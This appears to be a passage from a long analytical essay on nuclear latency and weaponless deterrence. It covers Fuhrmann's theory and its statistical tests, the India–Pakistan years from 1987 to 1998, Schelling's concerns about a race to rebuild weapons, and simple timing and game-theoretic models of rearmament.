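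Iraq tried to shorten the delay after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme and hoped to have a crude weapon by April 1991. Norman Schwarzkopf, the American general commanding the coalition against him, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device on his advancing troops. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had similar fears. For Fuhrmann, the episode illustrates how an unfinished bomb can worry an opponent. But it did not deter the coalition, which began its ground attack on 24 February. President George H. W. Bush declared Kuwait liberated four days later, before Iraq's deadline for the weapon.

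### When the threat turns into a provocation

A simple calculation shows why one and the same nuclear programme can deter one adversary and provoke another. The adversary holds back if its gain from attacking is smaller than the expected penalty:

Expected penalty = (probability of punishment if it attacks − probability of the same punishment if it does not) × cost of the punishment × discount for delay

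Suppose an adversary would gain 20 units from an attack and counts a rival's bomb as a loss of 60. It thinks the rival is 70% likely to build the bomb if attacked and 10% likely if left alone. Attacking therefore raises the probability of a bomb by 60 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 0.6 × 60 = 36. This exceeds the gain of 20, so the adversary holds back. If the bomb would arrive so late that the adversary counts only half the loss, the expected loss falls to 18 and deterrence fails.

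Now suppose there is no delay, but the adversary believes the rival has a 60% chance of building the bomb if left alone. Attacking raises that probability by only ten percentage points, so the penalty is 0.1 × 60 = 6. If the adversary thinks that bombing the rival's plants would cut the probability to 30%, the penalty becomes −18, and the attack is worth 18 units more to the adversary than an attack on a country with no nuclear programme.

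This calculation applies to the threat to build a weapon. Delay matters less when the threat is nuclear attack, because the destruction of a city would be a terrible loss even if it came a year later.

### Fuhrmann's obstacles and solutions

Delay is one of three obstacles that Fuhrmann says all latent states face. It makes the punishment seem smaller and gives the adversary time to stop the weapon from being built, through sanctions, bribes or bombing. Deterrence also then depends on the adversary thinking further ahead, from its attack to the building of the bomb and then to the bomb's use. Michael Quinlan, a former official in the British Ministry of Defence, objected that weaponless deterrence assumes "a world-wide and long-sighted wisdom" on which it would be imprudent to rely.

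Another obstacle is that carrying out the threat harms the state that makes it. The state has to pay for the bomb and probably endure sanctions and the anger of its allies. It can also carry out the threat only once, because countries rarely give up nuclear weapons after building them. Only South Africa has dismantled weapons it made itself. An adversary may therefore dismiss the threat unless the dispute is important enough to the state to justify these consequences.

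The remaining obstacle is that a latent capability can itself cause instability. Rivals may start weapons programmes of their own, or attack while they still can. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps count eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants for this reason.

Fuhrmann's solutions are the ability to make fissile material, high stakes and nuclear restraint. Plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium shorten the delay a great deal. Countries that built them have needed about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of material. Only seven of the eighteen countries that tried to develop centrifuges, the most popular method of enrichment in recent decades, succeeded. The plants also alert other governments to the possibility of a bomb. Fuhrmann compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Belgium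 might well have built a weapon first if both had tried, but only Argentina had an active programme for making the material, and it was the only one of the two that worried other governments.

A threat to build nuclear weapons is more believable when the stakes are high. Nobody would have expected Japan to build them because Russian military aircraft briefly entered its airspace in 2006, but a national humiliation would make the threat more plausible. During the Falklands war, staff at the US National Security Council warned that a crushing defeat would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear capability. Argentina lost and did not build one, so American officials may take such threats more seriously than the facts warrant, which helps a state that wants to deter.

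Nuclear restraint means convincing others that the state will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. The state can submit to inspections and avoid work that has no civil use, such as preparing a test site. In the calculation above, restraint lowers the probability that the state will build a bomb if it is not attacked, and so raises the penalty for attacking. But the evidence that reassures an adversary also removes its doubt about whether a bomb exists, so a state cannot get the full benefit of deterrence by proliferation and deterrence by doubt at the same time.

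A state that is close to a bomb also has trouble reassuring others. The political scientist Tristan Volpe, in a chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), argued that a state can extract the most from the United States when it first becomes able to produce fissile material, because each further step makes its promises of restraint harder to believe. Fuhrmann agrees that reassurance is essential but thinks a shorter lead time is generally better for deterrence. They differ partly because they study different situations. Volpe's states want concessions in return for stopping, so they depend on others believing their promise to stop. A state that relies on delayed attack needs the bomb to be ready in time, and its promises matter less.

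### What the statistics show

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled a dataset of 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012. They counted a country as latent if it operated at least one such plant, even a laboratory. They found preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to become targets in militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

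Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They looked at violent disputes and found no significant link between latency and being attacked. Latent states were no better at forcing concessions, were more likely to face American sanctions, and started more disputes. In their words, latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". A 2023 study by Jones and colleagues also found that latency made no difference to how often a state became a target.

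Fuhrmann's later work offers an explanation for the conflicting results. If latency helps states that show restraint and harms states that are racing for a bomb, the average effect across both groups could be near zero. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), the statistical chapter of his book, therefore examines what happens to four outcomes when a state becomes latent: fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops.

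In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk about the book, Fuhrmann (2024) gives the most detail on the test of foreign policy preferences. He measured how similarly the two states in each pair of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in pairs where one state had acquired enrichment or reprocessing with the change in similar pairs where neither had. The rivals' alignment improved by 8 to 12% for at least six years when the new latent state showed restraint, and worsened by 10 to 32% when it was racing for a bomb.

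Restrained latent states also had fewer crises, their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. States racing for a bomb deterred less reliably and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

UN votes are only a distant proxy for deterrence. A rival that votes more like a latent state may be treating that state more carefully, but calling off an invasion would be a much larger concession. The finding about crises is more relevant to deterrence.

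The distinction between restraint and racing also needs caution. Fuhrmann classified each programme by what the state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its adversaries believed. He acknowledges this gap, adds that officials in the same government often disagree about another country's intentions, and regards his statistics as secondary to his case studies. Those studies show that many leaders have believed in latent deterrence. For example, a Brazilian document from 1978 said that nuclear latency increased the country's bargaining power. But much of this testimony comes from the states that had the capability, and the beliefs of the states they hoped to deter would be better evidence.

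Selection is a problem for all these studies, because countries do not acquire latency at random. Enrichment and reprocessing plants belong mostly to rich industrial countries, several of them under American protection, which might have suffered few attacks anyway. This would make latency look more effective than it is. Countries in dangerous regions also have more reason to seek latency, which would make it look less effective. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that dictators with few checks on their personal power are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Weeks found that they start more conflicts. Some of the aggression that Mehta and Whitlark observed in latent states may therefore come from the rulers who wanted the technology rather than from latency itself.

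Fuhrmann's design deals with part of this by comparing each pair of rivals with its own past, which removes any difference between countries that stays constant. The design still assumes that the pairs would otherwise have followed similar paths. That assumption fails if a government starts racing for a bomb because it expects relations with a rival to collapse, and the collapse would then look like an effect of the race. The result for restrained states is less exposed to this problem, but a government might also choose restraint because relations are already improving. The data cover only 33 countries, so a few cases can make a large difference.

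The statistics moderately support the claim that latency combined with restraint brings some political benefit, but they offer little evidence that it prevents wars. They also all come from a world with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann thinks they give some reason to expect that latent powers could deter one another after disarmament, but no data exist on how these powers would behave without nuclear-armed protectors and enemies.

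### The theory after the strikes on Iran

In April 2025 Fuhrmann applied his theory to current cases. He thought Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were well placed, because they could make fissile material and nobody believed they were racing for a bomb. South Korea was in a weaker position and Poland's prospects were bleak. Iran had the technology but could not convince American and Israeli officials of its restraint, so it could not deter them by threatening to build a bomb. He thought it could still deter them through delayed attack or doubt if it persuaded them that enough of its programme would survive a first strike. That June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

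The strikes fit the general theory, which predicts that a country seen as determined to build a bomb will attract attacks, but they count against his suggestion that Iran's other two routes remained open. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran's ability to build a bomb seems at first to have discouraged a tougher American response to attacks by its proxies. As Iran's other forces weakened during 2024, its leaders probably came to see the programme as more important to their security and as a weakness. They concluded that advertising it might invite an attack.

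In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, published that August, Fuhrmann (2026) kept his three conditions and again named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the countries best placed to meet them. Their close ties to the United States make their restraint easy to believe. These ties also make the theory hard to test, because an adversary that leaves these countries alone may be deterred by American weapons rather than by their ability to build their own.

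### India and Pakistan, 1987 to 1998

For about eleven years, India and Pakistan came closer than any other two rivals to deterring each other with virtual arsenals. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but had not openly built a nuclear force since. Early in 1987, during a confrontation over a large Indian military exercise called Brasstacks, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. In March, President Zia ul-Haq told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build one whenever it wished. Neither country tested or openly deployed a weapon until 1998. Both came to rely on components they could assemble quickly, so the case provides little evidence about whether factories alone can deter.

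The main test came in 1990. An uprising against Indian rule had begun in Kashmir, and Pakistan was arming and training the insurgents. India sent more troops to Kashmir, and its armoured units stayed near the border in Rajasthan after their winter exercises. In April Prime Minister V. P. Singh told Indians to prepare themselves psychologically for war. In May President Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. Gates warned Pakistan's leaders that they would lose a war and urged both sides to step back. Tension eased within weeks.

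Devin Hagerty, an American political scientist, argued that nuclear deterrence had worked without deployed weapons. India had a strong motive to attack the insurgents' training camps on the Pakistani side, it had the larger army, and some of its politicians wanted to act. According to Hagerty, India held back because both governments knew the other might be able to reply with nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure that a small war would not escalate.

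George Perkovich reached a similar view. In a 1993 essay in *Foreign Policy*, he called the arrangement "nonweaponized deterrence" and proposed it as a middle way between disarmament, which neither country would accept, and open deployment. Each country would keep the ability to retaliate, but keeping the weapons unassembled would reduce the risk of an accident, an unauthorised launch or a hasty decision.

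It is unclear how close the two countries came to war and why they stopped. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1993 that Pakistan had prepared nuclear weapons for use during the crisis. American diplomats who served in the region at the time, including the ambassadors to both countries, disputed his account. American military attachés who toured the border areas had found neither army preparing to attack.

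India had other reasons for caution. Its army had just completed a long and difficult intervention in Sri Lanka and was fighting insurgents in both Kashmir and Punjab, and Singh led a minority government. Pakistan had reason to fear India's larger army. Gaurav Kampani, a scholar of India's nuclear programme, later argued that for years after India had nuclear weapons, extreme secrecy kept it from working out how to deliver them. If he is right, an Indian nuclear reply in 1990 would have been slow and improvised.

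Hagerty's explanation for India's decision not to attack the camps is still plausible, because a government does not need to be certain that its neighbour has a bomb to be careful. But the evidence for it is largely that a war did not happen, and the war might not have happened even without deterrence. Whatever deterrence existed also failed to stop Pakistan from supporting the insurgency, which continued throughout the decade.

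No treaty or inspectors kept India and Pakistan at this stage. In December 1995 American officials discovered that India was preparing to test and persuaded Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao not to. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that wanted India to become an open nuclear power, formed a government in March 1998. India tested on 11 and 13 May, and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

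Indian leaders could foresee Pakistan's reply, but it did not deter them. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the new prime minister, justified the tests to President Clinton mainly by pointing to China, which already had nuclear weapons. This matches Fuhrmann's account, in which deterrence by proliferation fails because the threat that one rival will arm has little effect on a state worried about another. India was also running out of time to test. Most countries had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and a test would have worse consequences for India once the ban was established.

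Openly declared weapons did not bring peace either. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and the two countries fought for more than two months. The years without deployed weapons were more peaceful than the first year after the tests. This is reason to doubt that openness immediately made the region safer, but it does not prove that latency had kept the peace.

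### Limited attacks, allies and prestige

Even an effective latent deterrent protects against only a narrow range of dangers. It works best against a slow, large war that threatens a country's survival. Fuhrmann says that for latency to help against an invasion like the American conquest of Iraq in 2003, a country would probably have to be within days of a bomb. Against a border raid or the seizure of a small island, a threat to go nuclear is hard to believe even if the weapon could be ready in time. A disarmed world would have to prevent such attacks with conventional forces, so countries with weak armies and strong neighbours have the most to fear from disarmament.

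Allies are harder to protect than a country's own territory. The United States has promised for decades to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend countries that have none. Waltz pointed out that many people doubted this promise even when the United States had thousands of warheads. He thought deterrence by latency was shaky even for defending a homeland and would "find no credit abroad". An ally would have to hold out while its protector decided to rebuild, made the weapons and then risked its own cities for the ally.

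The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz disagree. According to Ford, they think states with no ability to rebuild could form alliances with former nuclear powers that had kept it, and that such alliances would be "plausible and effective". They could be effective if the protector also stationed enough troops in the ally's country to stop a quick conquest. Those troops would provide most of the protection in the opening weeks. Without them, an exposed ally would have good reason to acquire a latent capability, and the number of states able to break out would grow.

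Schell's argument assumes that a violator wants a military advantage, which other countries can take away by rebuilding their own arsenals. A government that wants the bomb for prestige, to show its people and the world that it is a great power, would lose much less, because it could still point to its achievement after its rivals had caught up. It might also welcome the attention. The Bharatiya Janata Party wanted open nuclear status partly for national standing, and Pakistan's tests seventeen days after India's first did not take that status away.

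## The race to rebuild in a crisis

Weaponless deterrence depends on countries being able to rebuild their weapons if another country violates the treaty. That ability could also make a crisis more dangerous. If several governments can make nuclear weapons within months, each has to consider what will happen if another finishes first. One may start rebuilding only because it fears that the others have already started, which would lead to a reconstitution race.

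### Schelling and Kahn on war after disarmament

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much to shape Cold War ideas about deterrence, raised the problem in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". When abolition became a respectable goal again, Schelling (2009) returned to the problem in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complaining that hardly anyone who favoured abolition had asked what would happen in a major war. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented and used them before the war ended. In a disarmed world, governments would already know how to make them.

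Schelling argued that when a major war breaks out or seems likely, each government has to assume that the others will start rebuilding nuclear weapons, so it starts too. The first to finish could use its few weapons against the enemy's plants and laboratories while making more, and demand surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy abandoned its programme and let inspectors search for what was left. It could also try to kill the enemy's leaders. Any of these would count as self-defence, because the enemy was about to get the bomb as well.

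Schelling expected governments to prepare for such a race in peacetime, and wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." Governments would have plans to rebuild at a moment's notice, practice drills, and lists of other countries' nuclear facilities to attack.

Herman Kahn had a similar fear about a disarmament treaty that broke down. According to Ford, he thought that a country with a lead, because it had cheated or could rearm faster, might feel obliged to stop its opponent before the balance of terror returned, and might even see this as a public service. Kahn later used the term "mobilization war" for a contest in which the side that mobilises most effectively becomes dominant and can then restrain its opponent's diplomacy and military moves.

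Schell's treaty was meant to deter a government considering a violation in peacetime, which could expect to end up worse off for it. Schelling was more worried about a government already losing a war. Such a government has much less reason to care that its rivals will rebuild in response, and its enemies know this.

### The analogy with 1914

Schelling's historical model was the outbreak of the First World War, which he described in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints long passages from the book. Railways and army reserves allowed the European powers to put huge armies on their borders within days, but the timetables were so intricate that stopping midway would have caused chaos. The powers also prepared for defence in the same way as for attack. Russia could have mobilised against Austria alone without threatening Germany,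 but it could not then have switched to full mobilisation, so it would have been exposed if Germany attacked. Germany planned to win major victories before the slower Russian army was ready, so it had a strong reason to attack once Russia mobilised.

A reconstitution race would have some of the same features. A government that restarts its weapons plants as a precaution looks much like one preparing to strike, and the slower side has reason to fear the delay.

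The history supports Schelling's argument less than he believed. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his legacy, most historians now think the First World War resulted from deliberate political decisions, not from mobilisation schedules alone. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Schelling and other strategists drew the wrong lessons from the July crisis and should have paid more attention to its politics. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that arms races cause wars by themselves. Britain and France had the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, a naval one, but did not fight each other. If this view is right, the danger of a reconstitution race would depend mostly on the political dispute behind it.

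The technology also differs, so the analogy with 1914 exaggerates how fast events would move and understates how much the winner could gain. The German plan sent troops into neighbouring countries within days of mobilisation, so mobilising and attacking were almost the same act. A country that restarts a plutonium plant has not attacked anyone, and it can stop again without leaving its borders undefended. Its rivals probably have months to find out what it wants. But finishing first would bring a greater advantage than it did in 1914. An army that reached the border late could still fight, whereas a country that finishes its first bomb late faces an enemy with a nuclear monopoly until then.

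### How long one side would be armed alone

A simple model shows what determines the length of that monopoly. Country A starts rebuilding and has its first weapon after L_A months. Country B notices after d months, starts at once, and needs L_B months of its own. A is then the only armed country for

d + L_B − L_A months.

The table applies the formula to four imaginary cases. B's warning is the time from when B notices A's programme to when A has its first weapon, or L_A − d.

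| Case | L_A | L_B | d | A's first weapon | B's first weapon | A armed alone | B's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lead times | 6 | 6 | 2 | month 6 | month 8 | 2 months | 4 months |
| A is faster | 4 | 9 | 1 | month 4 | month 10 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Equal, with 6 months added to both | 12 | 12 | 2 | month 12 | month 14 | 2 months | 10 months |
| A is slower | 9 | 4 | 1 | month 9 | month 5 | never | 8 months |

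When the lead times are equal, A's monopoly lasts as long as B takes to notice that A is rebuilding. Adding the same delay to both L_A and L_B doesn't change the length of the monopoly; it only gives diplomats more time before the first weapon exists. In the last case, A's decision to rebuild gives B a four-month monopoly, so a slow country has good reason not to start a race it would lose.

The delay d must include the time B's leaders take to accept the evidence and act on it, since each month they hesitate extends the violator's monopoly by a month. David Kay, an American weapons inspector whom Ford cites, observed that politicians tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force a painful choice. Between the wars, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles.

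Longer lead times are also harmless only if B still notices A's programme just as early. Suppose A works in complete secrecy and B learns of the programme when A displays a finished weapon. Then d equals L_A, and A's monopoly lasts for L_B. Doubling both lead times from six months to twelve would double the monopoly from six months to twelve. A treaty that lengthens everyone's lead time therefore gives diplomacy more time if inspection works, but gives a cheat a longer monopoly if inspection fails.

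The formula covers only the period up to B's first weapon, and A may have twenty by then. Schelling argued in 1976 that the useful answer to whether a country "has the bomb" is a schedule of how many weapons it could make by what date. The formula also assumes that A does not attack B's plants during its monopoly. If A does, B may never finish a weapon.

### When arming becomes the best choice

A government in a crisis usually can't see what its rival is doing, so it has to decide based on what it expects the rival to do. The payoffs in the following game are for one side, and higher numbers are better. The other side's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

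| | Rival stays dormant | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stay dormant | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival stays dormant. Staying dormant is worth 4p on average. Arming is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Staying dormant is at least as good as arming when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, or when p is at least 50%.

If the payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5, arming is worth 5p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always one more than the 4p from staying dormant. Each side therefore arms whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1 instead of the 4 they would each get if both stayed dormant.

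These numbers are only illustrative, but the two games are standard in the study of international politics. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compared them. The version with a 3 is a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or leave to chase a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others. The version with a 5 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting even if he trusts the others completely. Reassurance can therefore be enough to keep the peace in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, someone has to change the payoffs.

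Leaders can also persuade themselves to arm by leaving out the possibility that nobody does. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, but not the case in which neither did. It concluded that Britain should build.

A real crisis is more like the Prisoner's Dilemma when lead times are unequal and detection is late, because both can give one state a long monopoly, which raises the payoff for arming alone. Strong conventional defences and certain punishment by other countries lower that payoff. If the payoff for being caught unarmed falls from 0 to −2 in the first game, a government needs to be 75% sure that its rival will stay dormant before staying dormant is the better choice. Jervis considers the fear of being caught unarmed the main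 force behind the security dilemma, in which the measures that make one state safer threaten another. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, and its patience makes the rival less nervous too.

A war can change the game even if the technology stays the same. Suppose one side is losing and now values the outcome in which both stay dormant at 2 rather than 4. For that side, staying dormant is worth 2p and arming is worth 1 + 2p, so arming is always better. The winning side still has the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, but it can work out that the losing side will arm, so it arms too. This is Schelling's argument in its simplest form, and it holds even if both governments sincerely preferred a disarmed world before the war.

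### Reasons to expect restraint

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Alex Bollfrass (2009), who worked on a Stimson Center disarmament project, rejected the idea that a few nuclear weapons would let a country dictate terms. He drew on Ward Wilson, who argues that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured the Confederate capital, but the war ended only when it had surrounded the Confederate armies. Small numbers of nuclear weapons are not especially effective against armies. Bollfrass added that the great powers would have agreed to disarm only if they had accepted this reasoning, improved their relations and arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. Governments would still have plans to rearm, but they would weigh the disadvantages before using them.

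In the terms of the game, Bollfrass thinks arming alone has a low payoff. He may be right about conquest. Japan's surrender in 1945 is the obvious counterexample, though historians disagree about how much the atomic bombs and the Soviet Union's entry into the war each contributed to it. But Schelling's first finisher could aim its few bombs at the enemy's nuclear plants, which are much easier to destroy than an army. The promise of enforcement is also weakest in the case that worried Schelling, because in a war between great powers the countries that are supposed to punish a violator are already fighting. And as Jervis points out, leaders who favour the existing order cannot bind their successors.

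Michael Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that governments would adopt doctrines of firing weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford replies that a doctrine is a weak safeguard, because the side that rebuilt first would have a powerful incentive to strike, whatever its published policy, unless the slower side's ability to rebuild were invulnerable.

History offers some support to both. The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It dropped two bombs on Japan within a month of its first test, in a war it was already fighting, but did not attack the Soviet programme in the peacetime years that followed. Two episodes from a single country can't establish a rule, but they fit Schelling's emphasis on war better than his claim that every crisis would be nuclear.

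Bruce Blair gave a different reason to be calm about a race to rebuild. He expected countries to begin by gradually raising the readiness of some forces. Those forces, along with dormant weapons that the enemy could not destroy, would provide "ballast" and make the next phase less unstable. He noted that the Soviet Union had raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. Ford considers the ballast argument an astonishing concession from an advocate of de-alerting, and asks why countries should give up ready weapons if they steady a crisis.

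Ford's objection goes too far, because ready weapons could have a steadying effect during a crisis of a few weeks and still be too dangerous to keep for the decades between crises. But the steadying effect Blair describes requires both sides to have some weapons that would survive an attack, so it is absent while only one side is armed. An alert that the enemy doesn't notice, like the Soviet ones, cannot provoke it, but it lengthens d in the timing model.

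The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, who thought latent powers could protect allies, would put the means of rebuilding deep underground so that a first strike would achieve little. They and others also find encouragement in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans a class of weapons even though much of the necessary technology has ordinary civilian uses. Ford answers that the convention has no system for verifying or enforcing compliance, that some states never joined, and that others kept secret programmes after joining. Neither the nuclear powers nor most disarmament advocates would accept nuclear abolition on those terms. Drell and Jeanloz themselves say it is not yet clear that a world without nuclear weapons can be stable.

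James Acton, whose debate with Perkovich appeared earlier, asks in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016) under what conditions states in such a world would have little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might. This extends his definition of stability for existing arsenals, in which neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Judging by the model and the game, the conditions would include similar lead times, early detection, plants that could survive an attack, and conventional forces strong enough that no government expected to lose its country while it waited.

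Acton's definition describes a balance at one moment. In *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, a project report on the transition to very small arsenals, Reppy and Kelleher (2017) consider it too narrow for a process that would last decades and face political shocks. They want relationships in which a disturbance sets off reactions that restore the balance. In a reconstitution race, each side's precautions instead give the other a new reason to speed up.

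Schelling briefly suggested one such correction, in which rivals facing unavoidable rearmament would agree to build small deterrent arsenals together, watched by the inspectors who had been enforcing disarmament. This would shorten or remove the period when only one side is armed. He was not confident that governments would manage it. The terms would be easier to negotiate in peacetime than after a war had begun, but a treaty with a schedule for rearming might seem to encourage rearmament.

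### Competition in rebuilding speed

Even without a crisis, governments would have reason to compete over how fast they could rebuild. Kenneth Waltz warned that countries with virtual arsenals would have to "worry incessantly" about falling behind. In the case with equal lead times of six months and a two-month delay before detection, A can extend its possible monopoly from two months to three by cutting its lead time to five months. If B does the same, the monopoly returns to two months. If they continue until both have lead times of three months, neither gains an advantage, but the warning shrinks from four months to one.

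Mazarr also recognised that a state might gain great leverage by rebuilding a handful of weapons first. A treaty could limit the competition by setting everyone's lead time, as Schell proposed, but inspectors would find a country's rebuilding speed harder to measure than its buildings. That speed depends largely on rehearsals, spare parts and weapon designs that are quick to manufacture. Lead times could also become unequal without any cheating if one country lost its skilled workers sooner than another.

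A long lead time leaves more room for diplomacy in an open race to rebuild, but it also leaves a country defenceless for longer if a rival builds in secret. No single lead time solves both problems, and the better choice depends on how much governments trust the inspectors.

### Hidden weapons

A country that has hidden finished weapons can rearm almost immediately. If country A reveals a secret stock on the day a crisis begins, and country B needs six months to rebuild, only A has the weapons for those six months. Kahn assumed that countries would hide some weapons or components merely as insurance against others doing the same, which was one reason he doubted that complete disarmament was practical.

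Schelling thought plutonium would be easy to hide. He wrote that enough for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or could lie at the bottom of a well, where the water would hide it from radiation detectors. Only a whistle-blower, he thought, would be likely to expose it. He believed that a responsible government would make sure it had such a reserve, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had one too. Bollfrass replied that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. If so, the problem would be limited to two countries, but they are former rivals with the most experience of building bombs.

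Hidden plutonium is less useful than a hidden bomb. In the worked example of the imaginary state, getting the material sooner did not shorten the lead time, because building the device took longer than getting the material. A former nuclear power with proven designs and practised engineers might mainly lack material, so a few kilograms of plutonium hidden in a well could save it months.

### Many latent states

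Schelling imagined ten to sixteen countries keeping plans to rebuild. Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, used the word "wildfire" for how this could spread. As more countries deliberately maintain the means to build weapons, their neighbours have more reason to do the same, and any one country's decision could set off many others.

The more latent states there are, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will stay dormant in a crisis. Suppose there are ten, and each believes that each of the other nine is 90% likely to stay dormant. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all nine do so is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. This is below the 50% that a government needed in the first game for staying dormant to be the better choice. At 95% each, the probability is about 63%, which is high enough. The calculation overstates the danger by treating any newly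 armed state as equally threatening to everyone, since an ally's bomb might be reassuring. But it also assumes that the decisions are independent, which understates the danger because the first state to arm makes the others more likely to follow.

Schell expected the balance at zero weapons to be less complicated than the Cold War balance. Ford thinks it would be more complicated, because more countries would be involved and each would have to compare its rebuilding speed with those of several possible enemies and combinations of them. Leaders might also be more careful if rebuilding by one country could lead others to rebuild. Peter Wilson, who co-wrote RAND's 1993 study, asked what American president would restart weapons production, except against an extraordinary threat, if this would create new nuclear powers around the world. Such reluctance would slow a race that began from a false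 alarm, but it would also lengthen the monopoly of a country that really was cheating.

### Missile defence

Missile defences could protect a country during the months when it has no weapons. Keith Payne, an American strategist, argued that they would shield the plants needed for rebuilding and reduce what a violator could gain from a head start. Schell thought the defender would have the advantage, because the violator's small force, built in secret and never tested, would face a large defensive system that had been tested and deployed openly. Ford made a similar case on behalf of the Bush administration in 2007, adding that even an imperfect defence could give other countries time to respond.

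But the violator can have defences too. A country that has just rebuilt five or ten missiles cannot deter an opponent that expects to shoot most of them down. In the timing model, A's effective monopoly would then last beyond B's first weapon, until B had enough missiles to get some through. Michael Brown, another contributor to Mazarr's book, therefore worried that virtual arsenals might require a ban on missile defences. Payne conceded that unequal defences could make an agreement on abolition harder to reach.

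This problem would begin well before arsenals reached zero. George Lewis, whose work Reppy and Kelleher summarise, argues that once arsenals fall below what defences seem able to stop, governments will want more warheads to be sure of retaliating. He expects this to happen when the largest nuclear powers have fewer than 500 weapons each, unless they limit the spread of defences. A race to rebuild arsenals would start with far smaller forces.

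Harald Müller proposes letting countries have defences but keeping each country's much weaker than the combined missile forces the rest of the world could rebuild against it. A violator could then stop one opponent's missiles but not everyone's. The proposal depends on other governments rebuilding together and risking retaliation themselves to defend the victim, a difficulty that also arises in protecting allies. Without such a coalition, large national defences would probably help the country that finished rebuilding first.

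Schelling's *Arms and Influence* offers a more general test. Defences make a crisis safer if they mainly protect the forces needed for retaliation, but more dangerous if they work much better against a force already damaged by a surprise attack, because the attacker could then strike first and shoot down what was left. For virtual arsenals, this test favours short-range defences around the plants over a shield for the whole country. Neither would stop a bomb delivered by ship or lorry, a route that a country with only one or two bombs might well choose.

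### The comparison with ready arsenals

Schelling preferred that governments keep some nuclear weapons. He counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and he described relations among the established nuclear powers as quiet. He argued that governments should not give up this quiet for a world in which a brief race to rearm could become their main concern.

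Reppy and Kelleher report that many people credit deterrence for the absence of nuclear war, while others credit luck and point to numerous accidents and misunderstandings that could have started one. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that Schelling treated chance as a risk that leaders could estimate and manage, which made nuclear crises seem more controllable than they were. Schelling also recommended exploiting such risks. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to demonstrate resolve and raise the danger for the Soviet Union. Ready arsenals tempt governments to bargain this way, and their stability depends partly on leaders choosing not to.

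When missiles are ready to fire, a false warning can lead to a catastrophe within an hour, even if nobody intended a war. In a world of virtual arsenals, a government that receives a false report that a rival is rebuilding would first give orders to factories and technicians. Officials would then have weeks or months to discover the mistake, although they might bomb the rival's plants before they do.

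As an invented example, suppose that ready arsenals carry a 0.5% chance of nuclear war each year. Suppose also that with virtual arsenals, a crisis serious enough to start a race to rebuild occurs once every twenty years, and one race in ten ends in the use of nuclear weapons. The annual chance is then 1/20 × 1/10, also 0.5%. If great-power wars became twice as common without the fear of immediate nuclear retaliation, the annual chance would rise to 1%. The damage would probably be smaller, because a restarted factory would at first produce dozens of weapons at most, whereas the nuclear powers had nearly 9,000 in 2016. But a race that continued for years could rebuild much of the old arsenals, and the conventional war that started it might itself kill millions.

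Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities. Schelling observed that some instability can make people careful, which could reduce the risk in either world. Passengers who might quarrel in a rowboat may sit still in a canoe. Leaders who knew that any major war could restart the nuclear arms race might try harder to avoid one, as Cold War leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis.

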